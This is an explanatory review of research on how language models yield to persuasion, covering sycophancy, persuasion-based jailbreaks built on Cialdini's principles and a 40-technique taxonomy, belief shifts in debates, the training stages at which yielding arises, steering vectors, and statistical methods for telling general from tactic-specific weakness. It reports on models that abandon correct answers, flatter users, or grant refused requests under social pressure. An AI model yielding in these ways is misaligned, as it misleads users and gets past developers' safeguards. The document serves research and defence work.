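# Is AI susceptibility to persuasion general or specific to particular tactics?

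## What does it mean to persuade a language model?

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies turn such models into chat assistants by training them to follow instructions, answer correctly and refuse harmful requests. This training can fail under social pressure. A user who insists that a correct answer is wrong can often get the assistant to withdraw it, and a user who flatters the assistant or cites an authority can sometimes get help it would otherwise refuse. In *Must Read*, a survey of research on persuasion and computing, Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues (2025) call this "AI as Persuadee", to distinguish it from the more familiar worry that AI will persuade people.

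A persuasion tactic is a recognisable way of pressing a model for a response, such as citing an authority, flattering, or repeating a demand. A model yields when it gives an answer, an opinion or help that it would have withheld without the pressure. Researchers have shown that models yield to many tactics, but it is much less clear whether these failures share a cause. A model that yields to both flattery and a bogus citation may have a general tendency to go along with the user, or it may have two separate weaknesses.

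The answer matters mostly for defence. If a single weakness makes a model susceptible to many tactics, a developer who trains it to withstand flattery has some reason to expect protection against other tactics, and a safety test can sample a few of them. If the weaknesses are separate, each tactic needs its own test and its own fix, and an attacker needs to find only one that the developer missed.

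"Persuade" is an awkward word to apply to a language model. Bozdag and colleagues adopt the communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe's definition of persuasion as a successful, intentional effort to influence another's mental state while the target stays free to choose. Whether a language model has mental states or free choices is a separate question. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Rogiers, Noels and colleagues, 2024) starts from an older definition that covers messages meant to change "the responses of another", and an experimenter can record responses. "Persuaded" in this sense describes a model's outputs without implying anything about inner belief.

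### Three outcomes with one name

Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy or good judgement. Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia and adds "I think it's Sydney". A model that answers Sydney, but would have answered Canberra without the remark, is being sycophantic. A model that would have answered Sydney anyway is mistaken, not sycophantic, and *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) excludes that kind of error from its definition. The user can also apply pressure after the model answers, for example by asking "Are you sure?".

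A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to grant a request its developers trained it to refuse. Most examples in the literature involve dangerous material, but the request can be trivial. In *Call Me A Jerk*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) asked a model to insult its user. If a model normally refuses to do that but does so after a few compliments, the compliments have worked as a jailbreak.

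The third outcome is a change in a stated belief over a conversation or debate. *Persuasion Propagation* (Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2026) gives an example about climate geoengineering. The model first picks the option in favour of research, then reads an argument that the risks outweigh the benefits, and picks the opposing option when asked again. The researchers then ask it eight unrelated questions before repeating the original one. They count the change as persisting if the model keeps its new stance and as faded if it returns to the old one.

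Their results also show why such experiments need a baseline. With the small model gpt-4.1-nano, 52% of trials ended in a lasting change of stance when the message used no particular tactic, compared with 63 to 69% when it used one. With llama-3.1-8b, messages with no particular tactic produced lasting change more often (87%) than messages using any of the five tactics (66 to 81%). So when a model changes its stance after a flattering or authoritative message, the flattery or authority may have had little to do with the change.

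Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, compared a model's stated position before and after a debate, as well as its actions in a task where the choice implies a position, such as choosing a vegan restaurant. After ten rounds, GPT-5 had shifted its stated beliefs in 54.7% of cases and its actions in 40.6%. Claude 4 Sonnet shifted its actions more often than its stated beliefs, in 40.0% of cases compared with 24.9%. Geng and colleagues add that both measures may differ from what the model represents internally.

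Experimenters judge these three outcomes by different standards. The question of Australia's capital has a right answer, so accepting a false one is an error. A refusal reflects a developer's policy. A change of opinion on geoengineering may not be a failure, since a good argument should move an open-minded listener. Bozdag and colleagues warn against training models to lose all malleability. Yielding rates from different kinds of experiment therefore aren't directly comparable, and a tactic that works well for one outcome may do little for another.

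### How training could teach a model to yield

Developers usually build a chat model in three stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large amount of mostly human text. The result is a base model, which continues text but doesn't reliably behave like an assistant. In instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains it on examples of instructions paired with good responses. In preference training, people or other models compare responses, and the developer trains the model to produce responses like the preferred ones. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known method for this stage.

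Each stage of training could plausibly make a model easier to persuade. Human text is full of people deferring to experts, returning favours and keeping to commitments, and Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, suggest that models learn these patterns along with the language. The example responses in instruction tuning are mostly cooperative, and raters who compare answers may prefer the one that agrees with them. Meincke and colleagues admit that nobody knows exactly why persuasion works on models, so this explanation is only a sensible guess.

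The preference stage has the most precise theory. Shapira and colleagues treat preference training as a reweighting: it multiplies the probability of each response by a factor that grows with its reward, the score a model learned from the raters' comparisons. Take a prompt that conveys a false belief. Let $p$ be the probability that the base model agrees with it, and let $\bar r_{\text{agree}}$ and $\bar r_{\text{correct}}$ be the average rewards for agreeing with the user and for not doing so. If the training pressure $\beta$ is small, the change in the probability of agreement is approximately

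$$\beta \, p(1-p)\,\big(\bar r_{\text{agree}} - \bar r_{\text{correct}}\big).$$

Preference training makes a model agree with a false claim more often when raters' preferences have led to agreement being rewarded more than the alternative. The factor $p(1-p)$, where $p is the model's probability of agreeing, is nearly zero for a model that almost never agrees before training. This kind of training therefore amplifies an existing tendency to agree, but has little effect when that tendency is nearly absent.

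Raters reward agreement somewhat. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) covers three collections of human comparisons and reports that preferred responses were a little more validating on average, but that ties were common and the largest margins often occurred where agreement was appropriate.

Direct measurements indicate that much of models' sycophancy arises before preference training. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three families of small open models whose developers had released a copy from every training stage. Three benchmarks measured whether the models gave up a correct answer under rebuttal, matched the user's opinions, and protected the user's self-image when giving advice. After instruction tuning alone, the models already showed at least 92% of the sycophancy they had after preference training. Preference training raised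 the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Human preferences may still have contributed earlier, because part of the instruction-tuning data was written by stronger models that had themselves been through preference training.

The same table also suggests that yielding is not a single trait. From base model to instruction-tuned model, opinion-matching and self-image scores rose in all three families, while the rate of abandoning correct answers fell in all three. A change in a single trait would have moved all of these measures in the same direction. The base-model figures are uncertain, though, because base models often produce malformed answers that are hard to grade.

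Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, found a similar split with a cleaner method. They gave 13 models multiple-choice questions and read the probability of each option directly, so no second model had to grade the answers. Base models already deferred to a claim placed in the question and gave more weight to a professor than to a stranger with a poor record. Across ten such comparisons on four datasets, the effect had the same direction in the base model and its released version in 196 of 200 cases. When challenged with only "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", base models mostly kept their correct answers, whereas released models abandoned more than half of the correct answers they had held least firmly. This habit was already present after instruction tuning.

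The two studies disagree here, since Yang and colleagues found that base models gave up correct answers 59 to 78% of the time. The difference is probably due to how they tested the models. Yang and colleagues used rebuttals that escalated to justifications and citations, and had a judge model grade free-form replies. Yao and colleagues sent an objection with no argument in it and recorded only the letter of the model's answer. If that explanation is right, a base model can keep its answer after a bare objection but change it when the objection comes with reasons. Either way, deferring to a source and giving in to an objection seem to be learned at different times. That counts somewhat against a single weakness, although both habits could still depend on the same mechanism.

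### The lists of tactics

Experimenters who compare persuasion tactics have mostly taken their lists of tactics from research on people. The most popular source is the psychologist Robert Cialdini, who set out six principles of influence and later added a seventh, unity. The descriptions below follow Meincke and colleagues and Cialdini's own summary in Influence at Work's *The Science of Persuasion*.

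- Authority: people follow the lead of credible experts and officials.
- Commitment, or consistency: someone who has agreed to a small request is more likely to agree to a larger one like it.
- Liking: people say yes more readily to those who praise them, resemble them or work with them.
- Reciprocity: a favour creates a sense of obligation to return it.
- Scarcity: an opportunity becomes more attractive when it is rare or about to vanish.
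- Social proof: people judge how to behave by watching what others like them do.
- Unity: people favour those with whom they share an identity, such as family.

In 2026, Meincke and colleagues tested all seven tactics on requests that models usually refuse. The tactics are mostly cues about who is asking and in what circumstances, and none is an argument. Testing only these tactics therefore can't show whether models treat evidence differently from social pressure, a distinction central to theories of human persuasion such as the elaboration likelihood model.

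*How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them* (Zeng, Lin and colleagues, 2024) gives a longer list, which does include arguments. It collects 40 techniques under 13 broad strategies, drawn from psychology, communication, sociology and marketing. It labels 31 of them ethical and nine unethical, depending on whether they harm the person being persuaded. The ethical ones range from logical appeal and expert endorsement to complimenting, storytelling and time pressure; the unethical ones include threats, false promises and rumours. In the paper's examples, which are about quitting smoking, a logical appeal lists the health risks, a negative emotional appeal describes the smoker's grieving family, and false information claims that one puff causes instant brain damage. The taxonomy is still in use, although the models tested, including GPT-3.5, are now of historical interest.

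Researchers made both lists to describe influence on people, and Bozdag and colleagues consider it an open question whether the tactics work the same way on models. The categories may not fit models either. Zeng and colleagues count expert endorsement and authority endorsement as two techniques, while Cialdini has one principle, and a model might respond to the two identically or quite differently. Meincke and colleagues also found that the size of an effect depended heavily on how they turned a principle into a prompt, so a difference between "authority" and "liking" in one experiment could come from the wording of the two prompts.

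### Directions inside a model

Some researchers look for an answer in the model's internals. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers treat this list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, where a direction is an arrow that tracks one behaviour. To find a direction for sycophancy, they record the activations for many sycophantic answers and for matching non-sycophantic ones, and take the average difference. Cosine similarity compares two directions by the angle between them. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. A direction can track a behaviour without helping to produce it, so researchers also use steering. They add the direction to the activations while the model runs, or subtract it, and check whether the behaviour changes.

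*Persona vectors* identifies directions for several traits, including sycophancy. Yang and colleagues built a sycophancy direction from 450 test items, each containing a user's biography and opinion, a question and two possible answers. Each item had two versions that differed only in the letter of the chosen answer. A second direction, built from a separate set of items in the same format, had a cosine similarity of 0.89 to 0.96 with the first, so the method was picking up something stable. Adding the direction to one model, SmolLM3, raised its sycophancy score on new open-ended prompts from 23 to 49.5 out of 100, and subtracting it lowered the score to about 17. In OLMo 3, subtracting the direction lowered the score, but adding it had little effect. Yang and colleagues suspect that their rule for choosing which layer to steer was the cause, because a layer the rule had excluded gave a larger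 increase.

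## What would count as general, and what as specific?

People who call language models "generally" susceptible to persuasion can mean at least four things, and good evidence for one may be poor evidence for another.

Sometimes, calling susceptibility general means only that a group of models, on average, concedes about as often to flattery as to authority or persistence. Checking this requires one concession rate per tactic, pooled over all the models. Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026) inferred general susceptibility from such averages in *SycoEval-EM*.

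A different claim, and the ordinary sense of general susceptibility, is that the same models give in whichever tactic is used, so a model that yields to flattery will probably yield to authority as well. Testing this requires results for individual models. Each model must face every tactic in the same scenarios, with enough trials to estimate how often it yields to each one.

Others use "general" to mean that the tactics act through one internal process. Even strongly correlated yielding rates can't establish that. A developer who works hard on resistance to flattery probably works on resistance to authority too, so the two weaknesses could rise and fall together across models without sharing an internal process. Researchers would need to find a direction in the model's activations using one tactic, then show that steering with it changes how the model responds to another.

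In a fourth, practical sense, susceptibility is general if a defence against one tactic also protects against the rest. To test this, a developer could train a model to resist flattery, for example, and measure how often it yields to tactics that weren't in the training, both before and after. The developer should also check that the model still accepts valid corrections, because a model that never changes its answer would seem to resist every tactic. A defence can fail to carry over even if the tactics share a mechanism, because the training may have taught the model only to recognise flattering phrases.

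### Splitting the yielding rate into parts

A simple statistical model makes the difference between general and specific weakness more precise. Let $p_{mts}$ be the probability that model $m$ yields to tactic $t$ in scenario $s$, where a scenario is a particular question or request. The odds of yielding are $p/(1-p)$, and the log-odds are the logarithm of that. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, 73% has log-odds of 1, and 27% has log-odds of −1. Then

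$$\log\frac{p_{mts}}{1-p_{mts}} = \mu + \alpha_m + \beta_t + \gamma_s + (\alpha\beta)_{mt}.$$

The baseline $\mu$ is the log-odds for an average model, tactic and scenario. The model term $\alpha_m$ is how much more readily model $m$ yields than the average model, whatever the tactic. The tactic term $\beta_t$ is how much better tactic $t$ works than the average tactic, whatever the model. The scenario term $\gamma_s$ is how much easier concessions are to get in scenario $s$ than in the average scenario. The last term, the model-by-tactic interaction, is how much more or less model $m$ yields to tactic $t$ than the model's overall susceptibility and the tactic's overall strength would predict.

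Differences in $\alpha$ are differences in general susceptibility. Differences in $\beta$ mean that some tactics are stronger than others, for example that authority works better than flattery. This could be true even if every model had the same single weakness. A specific weakness, in the strict sense, is an interaction between model and tactic, such as a model giving in to authority far more than you'd expect from how it handles everything else.

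The effect of the scenario, here the question the model is answering, is easy to overlook. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) tests six persuasion strategies and a baseline, and compares the questions models failed under all seven conditions with those they failed under only one. Failures unique to one condition were fairly rare. This overlap could reflect general susceptibility, or the models may have understood certain questions so poorly that any pressure was enough to make them fail. Most of the unique failures came from strategies aimed at the model's self-esteem or at confirming its existing views. Those strategies may exploit a separate weakness, or they may have been stronger.

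A fuller equation would also include a term for how each model varies by scenario. Without that term, an experimenter who tests flattery on medical questions and authority on history questions could mistake a model's poor knowledge of history for susceptibility to appeals to authority.

### Three invented experiments

Suppose three models each face three tactics. In table one, each model has its own yielding rate and the tactic makes no difference.

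| Table one | Flattery | Authority | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Model B | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Model C | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Average | 40% | 40% | 40% |

In table two, every model has the same three rates, in rotated order.

| Table two | Flattery | Authority | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10% | 40% | 70% |
| Model B | 40% | 70% | 10% |
| Model C | 70% | 10% | 40% |
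| Average | 40% | 40% | 40% |

The bottom rows are identical, so someone who saw only the tactic averages couldn't tell the two tables apart, even though the weakness is completely general in table one and completely specific in table two. In table one, you can predict a model's rate for authority exactly from its rate for flattery. In table two, that prediction would mislead you, because the correlation between any two tactics across the three models is −0.5, so a model that resists one tactic tends to be more susceptible to another. A developer who tested only flattery would pick model A as the safest, although persistence works on it 70% of the time. Every model and every tactic in table two averages 40%, so the model and tactic terms are all zero and the interaction accounts for all the variation.

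Unequal averages don't show whether susceptibility is general or specific either. Table three comes from the equation with a baseline of 0, model terms of −2, 0 and +2, tactic terms of −1, 0 and +1, and no interaction.

| Table three | Flattery | Authority | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5% | 12% | 27% |
| Model B | 27% | 50% | 73% |
| Model C | 73% | 88% | 95% |
| Average | 35% | 50% | 65% |

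Persistence now works much better than flattery, but the models keep the same order under every tactic, and none is unusually susceptible to a particular one. Switching from flattery to persistence multiplies the odds of yielding by about 7.4 for all three models. The yield rate rises by 46 percentage points for model B and only 22 for models A and C because a given change in log-odds moves a probability more near 50% than near 0 or 100%.

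In practice, some tactics work much better than others. *Gaslight, Gatekeep, V1-V3* (2026) reports results for 65 tactics on 12 models that process both images and text. On average, the models yielded to an appeal to statistics 86.5% of the time and to a question about their memory 25.5% of the time. These averages alone fit table three as well as they fit a set of separate weaknesses.

### An interaction can depend on the scale

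Table three has an interaction in percentage points but not in log-odds, and this dependence on scale is a general problem. Grossmann (2025) gives a small example in *The Problem with Interactions* that is easy to adapt to persuasion. Suppose flattery works on one model 60% of the time and authority 30%, while flattery works on a second model 80% of the time. For the second model to respond to the change of tactic as the first does, authority would have to work on it 50% of the time if both rates should fall by the same number of points, 40% if both should halve, and about 53% if both should change equally in log-odds. If authority actually worked 45% of the time, the second model would be unusually resistant to it by the percentage-point and log-odds standards, but unusually susceptible by the ratio standard.

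Rohrer and Arslan, in *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, show the same reversal with simulated data on a staff mentoring programme. Mentoring cuts the chance of quitting from 4.5% to 1.1% among remote staff, and from 46.0% to 32.1% among on-site staff. The effect is larger for on-site staff in percentage points but larger for remote staff in log-odds. They recommend reporting the effect on both scales.

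Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, revive an old result by the psychologist Geoff Loftus that a change of scale that preserves order can remove an interaction if the lines on its plot don't cross, but not if they do. Table two has crossings. For example, model A yields less than model C to flattery but more to authority, and this holds on any scale that preserves order.

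The choice of scale can change results in practice. In genetics, Costantino, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests*, examined 188 statistically significant interactions between people's genetic scores and their sex, and found that 46% lost significance under some rescaling of the trait. Taking logarithms removed the interactions for height but left most of those for testosterone. No comparable audit exists for persuasion tactics, but a reader should give more weight to a finding that two models change order from one tactic to another than to a finding that the gap between tactics is wider in one model than in another.

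Log-odds are still a sensible default. They suit any outcome that depends on a continuous quantity passing a threshold, and a model's preference for one answer over another could be such a quantity.

### Two summary statistics

The intraclass correlation measures how much of the variation in an outcome lies between groups, which in this case are models. For a logistic model, meaning one that works in log-odds as above, the usual formula is

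$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{model}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{model}} + 3.29},$$

where $\sigma^2_{\text{model}}$ is the variance of the model terms. The 3.29 is $\pi^2/3$, the variance of a standard logistic distribution, and it stands for the chance variation between attempts on the same model. The formula treats each attempt as a hidden propensity that leads to yielding only if it passes a threshold. The University of Bristol's *Partitioning variation across levels* considers this reasonable for exams with a pass mark and harder to justify for outcomes such as death or voting.

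The model terms in table three have a sample variance of 4, which gives an intraclass correlation of 0.55. Table one gives about 0.42 and table two gives zero, so the statistic separates the extremes. In less tidy cases, a high value shows that models differ overall, but not that their weaknesses extend evenly across tactics, because models can differ a great deal on average and still have large individual quirks. An analysis that leaves out the interaction has no separate term for those quirks.

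An analysis that includes the interaction between model and tactic allows a more direct measure of generality, $\sigma^2_{\text{model}}/(\sigma^2_{\text{model}}+\sigma^2_{\text{interaction}})$. This is roughly the correlation you would find between models' log-odds of yielding to two different tactics if you could test them without limit. With a between-model variance of 4, it is 0.8 if the interaction variance is 1, and 0.5 if the interaction variance is also 4. The measure comes from generalizability theory, the study of how far a score from one set of conditions carries over to others that would have served equally well. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) applies this theory to language models. Averaging over more tactics raises the coefficient, so in the 0.5 case an average over five tactics has a coefficient of 0.83. A five-tactic test could therefore rank models quite well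 and still fail to reveal a tactic that defeats a particular model.

Rank correlation compares only the order of the tactics, from weakest to strongest, in two models. Spearman's coefficient is +1 if the orders match and −1 if they are reversed. It is +1 for every pair of models in table three and −0.5 for every pair in table two. In table one it is undefined because the tactics tie. Rescaling the yielding rates doesn't change the coefficient, which is an advantage given the problem described above.

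Comparing how models rank tactics also has drawbacks. Three tactics have only six possible orders, so two unrelated models will agree completely one time in six. A gap of one point also counts as much as a gap of fifty. *Uncovering the Persuasive Fingerprint of LLMs in Jailbreaking Attacks* (2025) reports that models rank Cialdini's principles differently and concludes that each has its own "persuasive fingerprint". That conclusion holds only if the rankings stay the same when the test is repeated, because tactics of nearly equal strength will swap places by chance.

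Susceptibility can also be general when different tactics work best on different models. Suppose one model yields to three tactics 5, 10 and 15% of the time, and another yields to the same tactics 90, 85 and 80% of the time. The tactic that works best on the first model works worst on the second, but the first model is far less susceptible to all three. To find out whether yielding to one tactic predicts yielding to another, the experimenter should rank the models by how often they yield to each tactic and compare those rankings.

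### Floors, ceilings and small cells

We can learn almost nothing about which tactics are stronger from a model that never yields (a floor effect) or always yields (a ceiling effect). In the geoengineering experiment by Jeong and colleagues, llama-3.1-8b changed its stance so often without any particular tactic that using one could raise the rate by at most 13 points.

Models that always or never yield also shrink the differences between tactic averages. If four of ten models never yield, four always do, and authority works 50 points more often than flattery on the other two, the averages differ by only 10 points. If authority instead does 50 points better on one of those two and 50 points worse on the other, the averages are equal. The figures in *Gaslight, Gatekeep, V1-V3* suggest that such extremes are common. Appeals to institutional authority worked 75.2% of the time on average, with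 a standard deviation of 43 points. That is close to the largest standard deviation possible with this average, so most of the models must have been near 0 or near 100%.

The remaining difficulty is sample size. Suppose an experimenter tests 20 models and makes 15 attempts per cell, where a cell is one pairing of a model with a tactic. Fifteen is the smallest sample for which the software in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) reports any statistics. Each tactic's average, taken over 300 attempts, then has a standard error of about 3 points, while a single cell with a true rate of 40% has one of about 13 points. To find an interaction, the experimenter must compare the gap between two tactics in one model with the same gap in another. That comparison has a standard error of about 25 points, so the two gaps would have to differ by about 50 points to be clearly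 distinguishable from noise. Even if a model never yields to a tactic in 15 attempts, its true rate could still be about 20%.

The statistician Andrew Gelman (2023) gives the general version of this argument in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*. In a balanced experiment with two groups, the estimate of an interaction has twice the standard error of the estimate of the average effect. If the interaction is also half as large as the average effect, detecting it as reliably takes 16 times as much data. A study with an 80% chance of detecting the average effect then has only a 10% chance of detecting the interaction, and when it does detect it, it overestimates its size more than threefold. Larger interactions need less data. If a treatment has a large effect in one group and none in the other, the same sample is enough to detect both the average effect and the interaction,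 and reversals like those in table two are easier still to detect. So a small study that finds no interaction is decent evidence against wholesale reversals but poor evidence against anything subtler. Pooling all the cells helps somewhat, because an experimenter can then estimate the overall size of the interaction without knowing which model is weak to which tactic.

Repeating the same prompt is a poor way to add data to a cell. As *How many prompts, models, and runs?* explains, agreement between repeated runs shows only that the result holds for that one prompt and model. In the reasoning tests of *ReasonBENCH* (2025), repeats accounted for about 1% of the variation in scores, while much more came from particular systems doing better or worse on particular benchmarks and items. The wording of a tactic can matter as much as its category, so a hundred attempts spread over twenty wordings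 of flattery are a better test of a model's weakness to flattery than a hundred with one compliment.

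## Does research on people point to one route or several?

By the late 1970s, psychologists had run a huge number of persuasion experiments but agreed on very little. An expert speaker made a message more persuasive in some studies, made no difference in others and backfired in a few. In *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, Petty and Cacioppo (1986) tried to explain these conflicting results by how much the listener was thinking. Their theory describes two routes to persuasion, one through arguments and one through cues such as the speaker's status. But for most manipulative tactics, it predicts something closer to one general weakness than to a separate weakness for each route.

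### How the elaboration likelihood model works

Elaboration means careful thinking about information that bears on the issue. It varies continuously, from no thought to weighing every argument against what the listener already knows. Petty and Cacioppo assume that people want correct opinions but can't scrutinise everything they hear. How much they elaborate depends on motivation, such as a personal stake in the issue, and on ability, which includes knowing the subject and being free of distractions. Elaboration requires both, so a juror who badly wants to reach the right verdict but can't follow the expert witness may have to go by the witness's credentials.

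A listener with enough motivation and ability takes the central route and judges the arguments on their merits. Strong arguments then prompt favourable thoughts and persuade, while weak ones prompt objections and may push the listener the other way. When the listener does little of this thinking, called elaboration, strong and weak arguments have similar effects. Any persuasion that occurs then takes the peripheral route, through cues. A cue is anything in the situation that can change an opinion without the listener examining the arguments, such as an attractive speaker, a pleasant mood or the sheer number of arguments. As elaboration falls, influence shifts from arguments to cues.

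The peripheral route can involve a fair amount of thought. Petty and Cacioppo compare it to an unprepared student who picks an answer on a multiple-choice test because "c" has come up twice already. The student is reasoning about tests rather than about the question. Similarly, a listener who trusts a speaker for arguing against the speaker's own interests has made a clever inference without assessing what the speaker said.

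According to the theory, central-route changes should also last longer, predict behaviour better and resist counter-argument better, because the listener has tied the new opinion to other things they know.

The same feature of a message can play several roles. A speaker's attractiveness may be a cue to agree for someone who isn't paying attention. If the product is a beauty cream, a thoughtful listener may take the speaker's looks as evidence that it works. For a listener somewhere in between, attractiveness can be a reason to pay attention. In a 1983 experiment by Puckett and colleagues, an attractive source made strong arguments more persuasive and weak arguments less so. By contrast, distraction helps weak arguments and hurts strong ones because it interrupts the listener's thinking.

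These results make it hard to rank tactics by strength. If the theory is right, an appeal to authority has no fixed strength, and whether it makes a message more or less persuasive can depend on the arguments that come with it.

### The exam experiment

*Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion* (Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman, 1981) reports the classic test. In it, 145 undergraduates at the University of Missouri listened to a recording that argued for a compulsory exam in each student's main subject before graduation. Half learned that the policy might start the following year, and half that it would start in ten years, long after they had left. The recording was supposedly based on a report by either the Carnegie Commission on Higher Education or a class at a local high school.

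Both versions of the message contained eight arguments and were the same length. The strong version relied on data, including evidence that such exams had reversed a fall in achievement scores at other universities. The weak version relied on opinion and anecdote, such as the claim that a friend of the author had taken such an exam and now held a prestigious academic job. The table shows average agreement with the policy in standardised units. A control group that heard no message scored −0.18.

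| | Affected, expert source | Affected, non-expert source | Unaffected, expert source | Unaffected, non-expert source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong arguments | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.40 | −0.12 |
| Weak arguments | −0.38 | −0.58 | 0.25 | −0.64 |

Among students the policy would affect, strong arguments produced about 1.1 units more agreement than weak ones, and the expert source added about 0.1. Among the other students, strong arguments added about 0.3 and the expert source about 0.7. The two effects add up to a similar total in each group, as you'd expect if arguments and cues such as expertise trade off against each other.

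The evidence for this pattern is limited. Each cell had only about 18 students, and the interaction between relevance and expertise barely reached significance, with a test statistic of 3.92 against the usual threshold of about 3.91 for a sample this size. The source manipulation was also weak. On an 11-point scale, students rated the expert source's qualifications at 6.8 and the non-expert's at 5.7. The strength of the arguments affected this rating more, with an average of 7.6 after strong arguments and 4.9 after weak ones. Authority and argument are therefore hard to separate, even in an experiment designed to separate them.

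The most informative comparison is between good arguments from the high-school class and poor arguments from the Commission. Affected students agreed more with the class (0.61 against −0.38), while unaffected students agreed more with the Commission (0.25 against −0.12). Changing the scale can't remove this reversal, but the difference among unaffected students wasn't statistically significant.

Chaiken (1980) similarly compared five arguments from an unlikable speaker with one argument from a likable speaker. Uninvolved listeners were significantly more persuaded by the likable speaker, while involved listeners leaned only slightly towards the five arguments. Chaiken's evidence is stronger for uninvolved listeners and the other experiment's is stronger for involved listeners, so a real reversal between the two groups is fairly likely. Petty and colleagues object to Chaiken's design because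 listeners can count arguments without weighing them, so the number of arguments may itself be a cue.

Later research mostly supports the theory's claim about argument quality. According to Simply Psychology's *Elaboration Likelihood Model*, a 2015 meta-analysis by Carpenter covered 134 effects and broadly confirmed the central prediction. An earlier meta-analysis by Johnson and Eagly found that listeners with a stake in the outcome were more persuaded by strong arguments but less consistent in resisting weak ones. Resistance to weak arguments is what matters for defence, since a manipulator pushing a false claim will usually have weak arguments.

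The experiments also make argument strength seem better defined than it is. Areni and Lutz (1988), in *The role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model*, report that the usual manipulation confuses argument strength with argument valence, roughly how desirable the promised consequences are. Students who were affected by argument strength may therefore have responded partly to better promises as well as to better evidence.

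### One route with easy and hard evidence

In *Persuasion by a Single Route*, Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) offer a rival explanation called the unimodel. They treat cues and arguments alike, as evidence for a conclusion. Evidence persuades people who already hold a rule linking it to that conclusion.

In their example, Dr Smith, an environmental specialist, wants to ban freon because it destroys the ozone layer. One listener believes that anything that destroys the ozone layer should be banned, and accepts the argument. Another believes that experts are right, and accepts the conclusion because Smith is an expert. Under the two-route theory, the first listener takes the central route and the second takes the peripheral one, yet both have applied an if-then rule to a fact.

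If there is only one process, the exam results need another explanation. Kruglanski and Thompson argue that experimenters had made the cues too easy to process. In 13 prominent studies, they found that the arguments were almost always longer and harder to process than the cue, and that the cue usually came first. People who aren't trying very hard will pick up short information that comes early and miss longer information that comes later, whether or not it is an argument.

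They tested this with a long cue, a full-page résumé of the speaker, which students read before the speaker's letter in favour of compulsory exams. The résumé described either an expert on university curricula or someone who worked in physical education for elementary school pupils. On a scale from −4 to 4, students whom the policy could affect rated it 0.22 after reading the expert's résumé and −0.95 after reading the non-expert's. For unaffected students, expertise made no reliable difference. This is the opposite of the 1981 result, because the speaker's expertise mattered most to the students with the most reason to think about the policy.

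Another experiment varied the length of the source information. All the students had a stake in the policy, and half of them had to rehearse a nine-digit number while reading. When a two-sentence summary introduced the speaker, expertise raised agreement by 1.1 points among undistracted students and by 1.9 points among distracted ones. When the students read a full page about the speaker, expertise raised agreement by 1.9 points among undistracted students but lowered it by 1.1 points among distracted ones. Distraction therefore interfered with a long cue much as it interferes with long arguments. Neither theory predicts that distracted students would prefer the non-expert, and the reason they did is unclear.

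In the most telling experiment, Kruglanski and Thompson used short arguments in place of a cue. They gave 174 students two one-sentence arguments for a policy, followed by six longer ones, and varied the strength of each set separately. Among students whom the policy wouldn't affect, agreement was 0.93 when the short arguments were weak and 2.20 when they were strong, while the strength of the long arguments hardly mattered. Among affected students, agreement was 0.33 when the long arguments were weak and 1.94 when they were strong, and the strength of the short ones hardly mattered. The short arguments thus had the same pattern of effects as cues in the classic experiments.

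Defenders of the two-route view reply that the same information can serve different functions. In Simply Psychology's example, a tired listener uses a doctor's title as a shortcut, while someone facing major surgery scrutinises the doctor's credentials. Likewise, people given a page-long résumé may have scrutinised it rather than used it as a shortcut.

Defenders of the two-route model can also say that expertise affected how thoughtful students interpreted the letter, which mixed strong and weak arguments in the résumé experiments. Kruglanski and Thompson checked this by asking students to list their thoughts. With the long résumé, students' thoughts about the policy in general and new arguments of their own accounted for the effect of expertise, but their thoughts about the letter's arguments didn't. Kruglanski and Thompson count this against the two-route model because they limit the central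 route to thinking about the arguments presented. Petty and Cacioppo, however, say that elaboration typically generates thoughts beyond the message, so a defender could claim the same result as support.

Critics complain that this flexibility lets a researcher decide which role a variable played after seeing the data. Researchers also tend to infer how much people elaborated from the effect of argument quality, which elaboration is supposed to explain. The unimodel is also somewhat flexible, because relevance is subjective and a defender can always say that an experiment failed to make the cue and the argument equally relevant.

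The claim about lasting change is unsettled for a similar reason. In a 1985 experiment, Petty, Cacioppo and Heesacker paired strong arguments with a prestigious source and weak arguments with an unimpressive one. After 10 to 14 days, the difference in attitudes remained only among students with a stake in the issue. Kruglanski and Thompson point out that careful thought about the source could have made the difference last, just as careful thought about the arguments could.

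Kruglanski and Thompson are right that the early experiments confounded the type of evidence with its difficulty. Once that confound is removed, whether to call persuasion one process or two is partly a matter of definition. Comparisons of arguments with social cues, in people or in language models, should at least match the two for length and position.

### Many techniques, many explanations

Tactics with different names can work in the same way. *The Argumentative Structure Of Some Persuasive Appeal Variations* (2010) argues that one simple contrast underlies many of the message variations that researchers have studied separately. Those variations mostly concern appeals to consequences, which have the form "if you do this, something desirable will follow".

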